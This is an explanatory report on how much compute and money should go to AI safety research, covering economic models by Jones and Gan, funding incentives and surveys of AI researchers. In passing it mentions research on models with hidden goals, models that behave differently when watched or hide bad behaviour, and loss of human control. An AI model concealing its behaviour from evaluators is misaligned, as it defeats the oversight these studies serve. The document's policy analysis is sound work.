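| Human-feedback training to stop harmful answers | 50 | 3 | 6 | Safety | Capability | Capability |
| Interpretability tool to find hidden goals, also useful for debugging | 20 | 5 | 1 | Safety | Safety | Capability |
| Defence against malicious instructions on web pages | 15 | 4 | 2 | Safety | Safety | Capability |
| Test of whether a model behaves differently when watched | 10 | 3 | 0 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
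| Bias audit of a hiring tool | 5 | 2 | 0 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| **Safety share of research compute** | | | | **10%** | **5%** | **1.5%** |

The company's safety share falls from 10% to 1.5%, although its work stays the same. Under the looser wording in Larsen and Dean's list, it could treat the interpretability tool's capability benefit as minimal, and the share would be 3.5%. The strictest reading could also exclude the bias audit if the company used it to correct the audited tool and the tool's predictions became more accurate, since that would be a capability benefit. Only the test of watched behaviour would then count, at 1%.

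Purpose is the easiest thing to ask about, but researchers can give whatever purpose suits them. Judging by the larger effect requires comparing the value of fewer harmful answers with that of better ones, and it counts the whole project as safety or capability work even when the two effects are nearly equal. The company could instead divide each project's compute in proportion to its benefits, which would give a share of 5.8%, but this needs exact values for benefits that nobody can measure well.

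Excluding any work with a capability benefit from safety research avoids having to weigh its safety value against its capability value. But it also means that safety research stops counting as such once it proves useful for capabilities. If engineers found that the test of how models behave when watched also helped them train better agents, the reported share of safety research would fall even though the test's safety benefit had not changed. Such discoveries can come years after the experiment, when the company has already published its figures.

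In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track compute and also compare how fast safety and capability research are progressing. For example, companies could test how well AI systems do each kind of research, and ask staff how much AI speeds up their work. They suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up because its success is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its bad behaviour. If they are right, a company could keep its safety share constant, under any of the rules, while its safety research fell behind.

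### Two conclusions about funding

Some people conclude from the overlap that commercial demand already funds much of this work. In the example, 85 of the 100 units went to projects that also improved the company's models, and the company would have had reason to pay for at least some of those projects even without a safety team. If so, industry does more of this work than safety team budgets reflect, because product groups do similar work under other names. A donor who funds better human-feedback training may then only be paying for work that a company would have funded itself.

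The opposite conclusion is that safety work without commercial value is even scarcer than the totals suggest. If the company reports that 10% of its compute goes to safety, a reader may think that research on deceptive models and biased hiring tools gets all of that share, when it gets less than a sixth of it.

These conclusions are compatible, since both describe the same budget, but the second depends on commercial value, which is different from capability benefit. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't rise with capability, yet companies pay for it because a chatbot that explains how to make a poison is bad for business. A company that fears a discrimination lawsuit may likewise pay for a bias audit. Conversely, a general discovery about how models work might improve rivals' models as much as those of the company that paid for it, and so have little commercial value to that company. The 1.5%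 is therefore an estimate of how much work has no capability spillovers, and the amount that no company wants to fund could be higher or lower.

Commercial demand can also fall short of the safety the public wants. A customer wants a chatbot that seldom makes costly mistakes, while the public may want one that almost never helps anyone build a weapon, even if the last improvements cost more than any customer would pay. Someone who worries about fast progress will also count the capability spillover as a drawback of the research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model in which committing compute to safety early costs little, unless the safety work also advances capability.

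Interpretability, robustness and fairness each include some work that companies will pay for and some that they may never pay for, so the name of a field is a poor guide for an outside funder to where money is scarce. A grant is more likely to add something if the funder asks who else would have paid for each project.

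## Economic models of how much should be spent

Under the standard economic explanation, a company may turn down a worthwhile safety project because it would pay the whole cost but get only part of the benefit. This explains why spending might be too low, but not by how much. Charles Jones of Stanford University and Li Gan of Texas A&M University have tried to quantify parts of the problem with models. Jones asks how much a country should spend to avoid a catastrophe, while Gan asks where an AI company should find the compute for more safety research.

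### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a company is considering a safety project that costs $10 million and would be worth $100 million in total if the company published the results. The company would gain $4 million because its models would fail less often. Four rivals could use the results for free and would gain $4 million each. The public would gain the remaining $80 million from fewer accidents. The company would lose $6 million if it paid for the project alone, even though the project is worth ten times its cost.

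The five companies could split the cost, with each paying $2 million and gaining $4 million. But each company would do better by letting the other four pay, so the agreement needs some way to deal with free riders. Even a perfect agreement would leave some good projects unfunded. If the same project cost $30 million, the companies would gain only $20 million between them, and only a government or a donor would have a reason to pay.

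A race adds another cost. Suppose the project would delay the company's next model by a week, and rivals would take $20 million of its profits in that time. The company would now lose $26 million by going ahead. Most of the extra loss isn't a loss to society, because the rivals gain what the company loses. A race can therefore lead a company to reject even projects that would otherwise have been profitable for it.

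*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that safety research at frontier developers has high upfront fixed costs and that much of its benefit spills over to others. The race for market share, which some companies may see as a matter of survival, also gives them a reason to neglect safety in their research budgets. Trout adds that young industries with many venture-backed companies tend to be overconfident.

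One objection is that rivals copy capability research too, so the spillover argument alone suggests that companies spend too little on it as well as on interpretability, fairness and robustness. But a company can recover more of what it spends on capability research, because it can sell a more capable model. Some of the customers it wins come from rivals, which is a gain to the company but not to society. If more capable models also raise the risk to everyone else, companies may well do too much capability research even though some of its benefits go to others. Someone who doesn't believe in that added risk can accept the public-good argument and still think that the next dollar should go to capability research.

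Making research cheaper for everyone might not make AI safer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competition between identical developers. In the model, cheaper compute makes systems safer only if safety has higher returns to scale than performance, meaning that raising spending on both by the same proportion would improve safety relative to performance. Otherwise, developers use the cheaper compute to build systems whose added dangers outweigh the extra safety work. Subsidizing only safety research would avoid this, but the funder would have to be able to tell which research counts as safety research.

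### Liability, reputation and customers

Liability can give a company a financial reason to consider some of the public's benefit. If courts made AI companies pay for all the harm they caused, much of the $80 million in the example would become savings for the companies, and they would fund the project without help.

A company has too little financial reason to prevent an accident that would do more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, and a $100 million project would lower the chance of the accident by one in 10,000. On average, the project saves society $500 million. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the project saves its owners only $50 million, and they turn it down. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". If its managers expect the government to rescue it, they have even less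 reason to pay for the project.

Reputation is a similarly limited incentive for safety. Trout discusses the harm that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would do to the whole industry's reputation. That risk gives every company a reason to care about safety. But the company that had the accident wouldn't bear all the damage, and each company would like its rivals to do most of the work of preventing one.

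Customers do most to counter underinvestment in safety when they are the ones harmed. If an AI agent deletes a client's files, the client may switch to a competitor, so the developer has a good reason to study why agents fail. Trout finds that market pressure reinforces the incentives created by liability for accidents involving a company's own products and for small risks, but is a much weaker check on catastrophes that mostly harm other people. Companies could therefore spend about the right amount on everyday reliability but far too little on preventing disasters.

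Trout proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. This insurer would pay for an accident at any member, so the benefit to rivals would no longer discourage members from funding research that helped all of them. The insurer would still need enough money to cover the losses and a way to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund his research.

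Competition may also hurt careful companies less than the race argument implies. The usual claim is that rivals will undercut any company that pays for expensive safety measures. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, and that a company could use a slow, expensive and very safe system for only those tasks. If that system costs ten times as much to run and handles 1% of the work, total running costs rise by 9%. The company would still have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, and somebody would have to pay for the research that makes the safe system possible.

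### Jones's model of extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much income people should give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He deliberately leaves out altruism, so the typical person in his model cares only about her own life.

She has an income *y*. She spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*, which gives her satisfaction *u*(*c*). At the end of a period of about ten years, AI causes extinction with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, she enjoys the rest of her life, worth *V*. A factor *β* makes the future count slightly less than the present. She chooses *x* to maximise

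*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*.

At the best level of spending, the satisfaction she loses by giving up one more dollar equals the resulting fall in the risk multiplied by the value of her future:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

The model assumes that everyone spends *x* together. A selfish American acting alone would spend nothing, because she would bear the whole cost of each dollar and get about one 340-millionth of the benefit to the country. Jones's result therefore describes what a government should spend on behalf of selfish citizens, not what they would spend by themselves.

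Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to use. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, so a 1% increase in spending would reduce a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He considers 1% a reasonable figure for the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so *s* is about 1.8% of GDP.

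Jones also solves a fuller version that accounts for how effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

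| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

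More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend. At 80%, that amount is lower than in the baseline because less money is enough to remove most of the removable risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, typically because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

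He supports these numbers with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

### A problem with the ten years

The percentages in the table look much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, more than three times as much. The recommended 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP.

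The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The formula counts the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the satisfaction people give up to pay for it. If the formula counts all ten years of cost and everything else stays the same, the first dollar returns about 42 cents, and optimal spending in the baseline drops from 15.8% to zero. It also drops to zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it drops to about 5%.

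The short calculation needs the same correction, which lowers its answer from 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP a year. The answer stays above zero because the calculation assumes that a 1% increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01%, which makes the first few projects extremely valuable. In the fuller version, the first billion dollars do little more good than the hundredth billion. Real research probably lies somewhere in between, with a few excellent projects and many mediocre ones, so the fuller version's zeros shouldn't be taken as advice to spend nothing.

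Jones's simplest argument, given in the abstract of the published chapter, doesn't depend on the formula. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the risk. In the abstract, Jones also keeps the draft's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. On the corrected arithmetic, that conclusion holds only if the risk is larger, the spending is more effective or future generations are given some weight.

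The size of the risk matters most. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged and all ten years of cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The researchers weren't asked about the next ten years specifically, so 5% may overstate the ten-year risk.

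Nobody has measured the effectiveness of spending either. Valuing 340 million American lives at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion of research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 3.4 million. The best billion dollars of safety research could plausibly do that much, but no experiment could confirm it. This calculation is still the most useful thing to take from Jones's approach, because it shows how small a reduction in risk would justify a modest budget.

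Jones's *x* could include more than research, such as defences against engineered viruses or, as in the Covid comparison, output that people give up by moving more slowly. One percent of American GDP, about $290 billion a year, would be far too much for a research field of a few thousand people alone. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

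### Gan's model of compute

Gan's model covers the 18 months between the arrival of AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts. It starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Danger accumulates in two ways. Every month that a capable model is in use adds some, because the model has more opportunities to do harm. Every gain in capability also adds some, however slowly it comes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half of the learning at a 5% share happens without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns. If *s* is safety's share of compute, then

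speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%).

Tripling safety's share to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only about 37%.

A regulator wants to reduce the danger but won't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value they would have received from services in those 18 months. Value rises with the square root of compute, so cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% takes away 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value (√(35.2 / 45) ≈ 0.885).

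| Plan | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more early, then nothing | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| The same idea in twelve steps | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

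The last three plans cost customers the same amount in total, but early safety research reduces danger more because its results last for the rest of the period. It also takes less from customers, since the company has less compute and weaker models at the beginning. Changing only the timing lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly seven percentage points.

In Gan's model, the best customer-funded plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting chance is lower. In both cases, the plan cuts *H*, the total danger over the period, by about 49%, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>, so the same proportional cut in *H* gives different percentages from different starting points.

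None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and Gan chose 25% as a lower case. The value of safety research is also an input. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if developers had to make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the value of safety research to match. On that assumption, a year of safety research with 5% of the compute reduces all later danger by about 64%. Someone who thinks researchers have no idea how to control such systems would enter a much lower value and get a much smaller improvement. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months.

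### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

In the plans above, all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers. Gan also lets the company take compute from capability research, which slows progress. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also lengthens exposure to each dangerous model. In the baseline, the benefit of extra time outweighs the harm of longer exposure, so a unit of compute reduces danger by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

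However, slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that research no longer needs after the 18 months. If customers could then use all of that compute, their share would jump to 95%, and any delay would hurt them a lot. In that case, taking compute from customers now reduces danger with less loss. If they could not use more than their original 45%, delay would hurt them less, and capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes when customers can use about 63.5% of the compute.

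The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, because each unit taken from it then causes less delay. Gan notes that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. He reads this as a case for slowing capability research, but says that the 73% includes free users and internal use. Subtracting the largest plausible cost of free access leaves about 66%, and subtracting safety research, at 6% of the remainder, leaves 62%, just below the threshold. If free access cost nothing, subtracting safety research alone would leave about 69%. Anthropic's accounts are therefore too imprecise to show whether capability research's share is above 64%.

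The result is even more sensitive to how customers value extra compute. Gan assumes, rather than estimates, that this value grows with the square root of compute. If it levels off much faster, capability research should always pay. If it levels off more slowly, customers should pay in both of his main cases. The starting probability of catastrophe does not affect who should pay.

Gan's model doesn't determine how much to spend, because the regulator chooses in advance how much of the value of their services customers may lose. The model sets this limit at 11.5%, but raising it keeps reducing the chance of catastrophe. If customers can use all the freed compute, the best plan lowers that chance from 75% to 34% with a limit of 34.5%, and to 21% with a limit of 69.1%. To choose between these limits, the regulator would need to put a value on avoiding catastrophe, as Jones does.

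The model also leaves out the race between companies. It has one company, which follows the regulator's orders, and represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on any delay. A real company could reject every plan in the table because its customers would move to a competitor that hadn't cut service.

### The 25% rule and nuclear power

A post on LessWrong proposes the simpler rule that AI companies should use 25% of their compute for safety, based on the share of nuclear plant costs that goes to safety. A quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is about $1.5 billion, or four times the rough estimate of $360 million for its safety research. A quarter of all its compute spending would be $2.2 billion.

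A nuclear plant and a frontier AI model can both harm people who never bought anything from their owners, and in either field an accident at one company can set back the whole industry. These are good reasons for outsiders to require more safety than the owners would choose, but they don't help determine whether 25% is the right figure.

Choosing a percentage for safety spending is difficult partly because it is unclear which total to measure it against. Pielke explains in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that nuclear plants are cheap to run and expensive to build. The newest American plant, Vogtle 3 and 4, cost about $15,700 per kilowatt of capacity, roughly twenty times as much as a gas plant. If safety made up 40% of the cost of building a plant and 10% of the cost of running it, its share of the total would fall between those figures, depending on how many years of operation were included.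 The same ambiguity applies to AI, where 25% of research compute is much less than 25% of all compute.

How much a nuclear plant spends on safety also depends on what regulators require, which may be too much or too little. Pielke blames much of the high construction cost on federal rules that treat nuclear power more strictly than gas. If he is right, setting AI's safety spending at the same share as a nuclear plant's would carry over the mistakes of nuclear regulation. An inspection that delays a plant by a year adds interest payments whether or not it makes the plant safer.

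Most importantly, a nuclear operator spends its safety money mainly on measures engineers already understand, such as containment structures, backup cooling and staff training. The closest equivalent at an AI company is monitoring, not research. A company that monitored everything at OpenAI's rate would use a sixth of its compute on monitoring, which is two thirds of the way to 25%, without running any new experiments. Nobody yet knows how to contain a system more intelligent than its operators, and the cost of known safeguards is a poor guide to the cost of discovering new ones.

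On the assumptions of Gan's model, if safety got a constant 25% of all compute and customers gave up the difference, they would lose about a quarter of the value of their services. Interpolating between his results gives a rough estimate that the rule might cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 46%. The chance would keep falling with a larger share, to about 41% at 31% of compute, so the model gives no particular reason to choose 25%. The same reasoning would apply to the third of research budgets that some researchers call for.

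A fixed percentage is easy to state, and the spending it requires grows with the company. If it applied to every developer, none would fall behind its rivals by complying. These are reasons to have some minimum, but they apply equally to 10% and 40%.

### Robustness and fairness

Both models are about catastrophes, so they cover only part of safety-relevant research. Robustness matters in Gan's model only to the extent that it prevents misuse or loss of control. Stopping terrorists from getting help with a weapon would reduce the danger, but helping a delivery robot cope with snow would not. Customers are often willing to pay for ordinary reliability of this kind, so the public-good argument for it is weaker.

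Neither model includes the benefits of fairness research. A bias audit uses money and compute but doesn't lower the chance of extinction or loss of control, so the best amount to spend on it in either model would be zero. That result follows from the omission and isn't evidence that fairness research is a waste of money.

The public-good argument applies well to fairness, because the people a biased system harms are often not its customers. When an employer buys a hiring tool, the applicants the tool wrongly rejects have no say. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would save applicants $5 million in lost wages, but would gain the employer only $200,000 from better hires and avoided lawsuits. The employer won't pay for it. Discrimination law is meant to close this gap, but an applicant who never learns why she was rejected can't sue. A new method for detecting bias would also be available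 to every company that sells such tools, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to develop it.

Estimating the right budget for fairness research would take different inputs from the ones Jones uses: how many people a system affects, how much a wrong decision harms each of them and how many such decisions the research would prevent. Some of these are easier to measure than the chance of extinction. For the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, researchers could estimate how many more Black patients a corrected version would refer for care and how much their health would improve. Other harms are harder to put in dollar terms, such as the insult of unequal treatment to someone who loses no money by it. The resulting budget would almost certainly be far below 1% of GDP, but it could still be many times what fairness research receives now.

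## What researchers and the public say the balance should be

The right amount of safety research depends partly on how much people value safety, which surveys can help measure. Most AI researchers who have answered such surveys want safety research to get more priority, but they were not asked how much more.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth in a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research project, began in 2016. Each covers people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The three surveys up to 2023 asked how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five answers from "much less" to "much more". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compare their results.

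The newest edition of the survey came out in September 2026, although researchers answered it in December 2024. It seems to have repeated the question, since *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research.

| Year of answers | Respondents to the survey | Answers to this question | Wanted more or much more priority |
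|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,329 | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 72% |

Only the rise between 2016 and 2022 is clearly more than chance. The 2016 figure comes from 167 answers, so chance differences in who replied could move it by seven or eight percentage points either way, well short of the nineteen-point rise. The four-point rise since 2022 is within the margin of error.

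The original report on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives the share of respondents who thought safety research should have more priority as 47% instead of 49%, a negligible difference here. About 41% thought it had roughly the right priority, and 11% thought it should have less.

The shift may have happened soon after 2016. In a survey conducted in 2019, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found 68% in favour of giving safety more priority. But that survey defined safety more broadly than the 2016 one, which the paper warns could explain the difference. AI Impacts used the same definition in 2016 and 2022, so a change in definition does not explain the rise it found.

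### Who replied

For the newest edition of its survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

The 2023 edition had a response rate of 15%. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one commenter suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. The commenter acknowledged that the survey team had tried to limit this bias and found no sign of it in the answers to individual questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate the surveys' methods.

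Of the 10% of invitees who replied, 72% want more safety research. For that not to be the majority view among everyone invited, support among those who didn't reply would have to be below about 48%, or 24 points lower than among those who did. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference between colleagues who publish at the same conferences. The exact figure of 72% is much less certain than the existence of a majority.

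The survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier developers, because their employers publish less than they used to. This matters because these researchers know the most about what companies spend. The six venues are also general, so the survey may miss fairness researchers who publish mainly in law, social science or specialist conferences.

On the other hand, most respondents have little to gain from their answer. Only 1.5% of the papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences in 2023 were about frontier safety. Most respondents who asked for more safety research therefore work on something else, and could lose funding or students if society shifted resources to safety.

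### What they were asked to prioritise

AI Impacts defines safety research as AI research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what they can do. The definition excludes risk reduction that comes simply from making systems more capable. A project therefore counts as safety research if its main purpose is to reduce risk, even if it also improves capabilities.

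The definition covers fairness, because a biased system is a potential risk, but most respondents had to infer this. In the earlier editions, AI Impacts gave four examples of safety research. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, these examples included research on long-term existential risks and formal verification (using mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification). In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about bias.

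This made almost no difference. The two groups' average answers were 0.03 standard deviations apart. With 1,329 answers, a true gap of more than about 0.15 is unlikely. Perhaps respondents already thought of bias as a safety problem, or one more example on a list didn't affect them. Respondents gave one answer for safety research as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many want more fairness research.

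Other survey questions suggest what respondents had in mind. In 2023, 86% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by extreme concern, and bias that worsens injustice came sixth, just ahead of a powerful AI system whose wrong goals cause a catastrophe. The newest edition found a similar pattern, with 83% concerned about false information and fewer than half about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Many respondents who want more safety research may therefore be thinking of deepfakes, which fairness research and most alignment research would do little to address.

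Researchers were also pessimistic about interpretability. In 2023, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Someone who expects the problem to remain unsolved might want to spend more on it, or might think it too hard to be worth the money.

### Important problems and the next dollar

AI Impacts came closer to asking about trade-offs when it showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a simple statement of the alignment problem. In 2023, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

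A problem can be very important and still be a poor use of another year's work if nobody has a promising way to attack it or if the systems needed to test it don't exist yet. Given these answers, the 72% is not reliable evidence of where respondents think the next dollar should go.

Most of them don't want to slow down capability research either. Asked in 2024 which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. If this question and the one on safety had similar respondents, at least a third want more safety research but not slower progress. They presumably want the extra money to come from somewhere other than capability research, or expect both budgets to grow.

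### The call for one third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which is the best-known specific figure. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, wrote the paper with others including the AI researchers Dawn Song and Pieter Abbeel and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The journal *Science* published it in 2024.

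Their main reason is that many technical problems remain open, and some may need major advances. They argue that without this progress, a developer has to choose between building an unsafe system and falling behind rivals who take more risks. If the problems remain too hard to solve, governments would need extreme measures to stop companies from neglecting safety. This is a good argument for spending more, but it doesn't show that the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

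The paper describes the proposed amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which suggests that the aim is rough equality. But if safety gets a third of the budget and capability research gets the rest, capability research gets twice as much. The two would be equal only if another third went to work that is neither, such as adapting a finished model for a customer.

The proposal would be a large change for companies. If Anthropic divided its research budget like its compute, with 6% for safety, it would have to increase safety spending more than fivefold to reach a third, assuming the money came out of capability research. If it left capability spending unchanged, it would have to increase safety spending nearly eightfold.

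Governments are even further from a one-third share. A third of what American civilian agencies spend on AI research would be roughly $1 billion a year, about twice what the six largest AI safety funders gave in 2025.

Many kinds of work count towards the one-third target, though. The paper's list of problems includes defences against influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks, so a company could meet part of the target with security work that most counts of safety research exclude. Fairness research could qualify as work on ethical use, but a company could meet the target without funding any.

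### Researchers who disagree

Critics have mostly disputed the fears behind such proposals, rather than the proposed fraction. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI, and through it what people read and hear. Other sceptics mentioned there make the distraction argument and add that talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies.

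Someone who accepts these arguments could still want to change the research balance, with less money for controlling superintelligent systems and more for fairness, or for interpretability tools that let outsiders inspect a dominant company's model. LeCun's view bears on which risks researchers should study, which a single percentage for "safety" doesn't show.

There is more support for a change of emphasis than for smaller budgets. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered in their own words. Only 3% said existential risk worried them most, and it didn't reach the top ten concerns. In the newest AI Impacts survey, by contrast, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Portfolio points out that a person can take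 an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about everyday ones.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who publish at computational linguistics conferences, in which 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part.

Researchers who think the public misunderstands AI research may still want more safety research. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from such misunderstanding. Since 70% wanted safety research to get more priority, at least about a quarter probably held both opinions.

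### The public

Pollsters often ask the public about AI, but seldom about how to divide research budgets. In a typical example, a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

Pessimism about AI doesn't necessarily mean support for more safety research. A pessimist might prefer strict laws or less AI, and might not trust researchers to fix what she dislikes. A worry about losing her job would give her little reason to fund robustness research. Members of the public also predicted less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another study that Portfolio cites. People who expect slow progress may see less urgency in safety research, even if they dislike where AI is heading.

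### More than what?

Few respondents can know how much safety research currently gets. AI Impacts collected its latest answers almost two years before Anthropic published its 6% figure. One respondent may believe that safety gets 1% and want it to get 2%, while another believes it gets 10% and wants it to get a third. Both would answer "more", but if the true share is 6%, the first respondent wants less than safety already gets.

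Respondents may not track the current level closely. Frontier safety's share of papers at the three largest conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024, but the proportion of respondents who wanted more did not fall. If they had a fixed target and followed these numbers, some should have been satisfied by 2024. Alternatively, their targets may have risen, since the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two surveys. Or most of them may want a share so far above 4% that the increase didn't change their answers.

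A better survey would give respondents the best available estimates of current spending, then ask them to divide $100 between capability research, interpretability, robustness, fairness and alignment, so that each extra dollar for one field would come from another. The estimates would influence the answers, so the survey team should vary them between respondents to measure the effect.

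## The argument for well-funded independent institutions

Surveys show that most AI researchers want more safety research, but not who they think should do it. If all the new money went to teams inside AI companies, the companies would also decide which questions the teams studied and which answers they published. Some people therefore want this work to have institutions of its own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

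- Some of the research takes years, a lot of computing power and close access to advanced models.
- Some of its results will embarrass the developers of those models or cost them money.
- People who depend on a developer are less likely to look for such results or to publish them.
- So somebody who doesn't profit from the outcome has to pay for the research, and keep paying.

An independent funder can provide money for as long as it likes, but developers still control access to their models.

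### Time, compute and access

The compute gap between companies and universities is the best-documented part of the argument. MIT Sloan describes a 2023 paper in *Science* by Neil Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed that compared the resources companies and universities put into AI research and the results they produced. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. They built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On twenty benchmarks, companies had the leading model, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020.

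The three researchers had no direct data on compute, so they used model size as a stand-in. In 2021 the average company model for classifying images was 29 times as large as the average academic one. That figure is old, but the contrast between Anthropic's safety staff and MATS fellows suggests the gap is still very wide.

Grants would close only part of the gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) names lack of funding as a key cause, but adds that running large clusters of chips requires staff who understand distributed computing. Many leading company research groups belong to cloud providers, which already employ such staff. A university that won $50 million for chips would also have to hire people with these skills.

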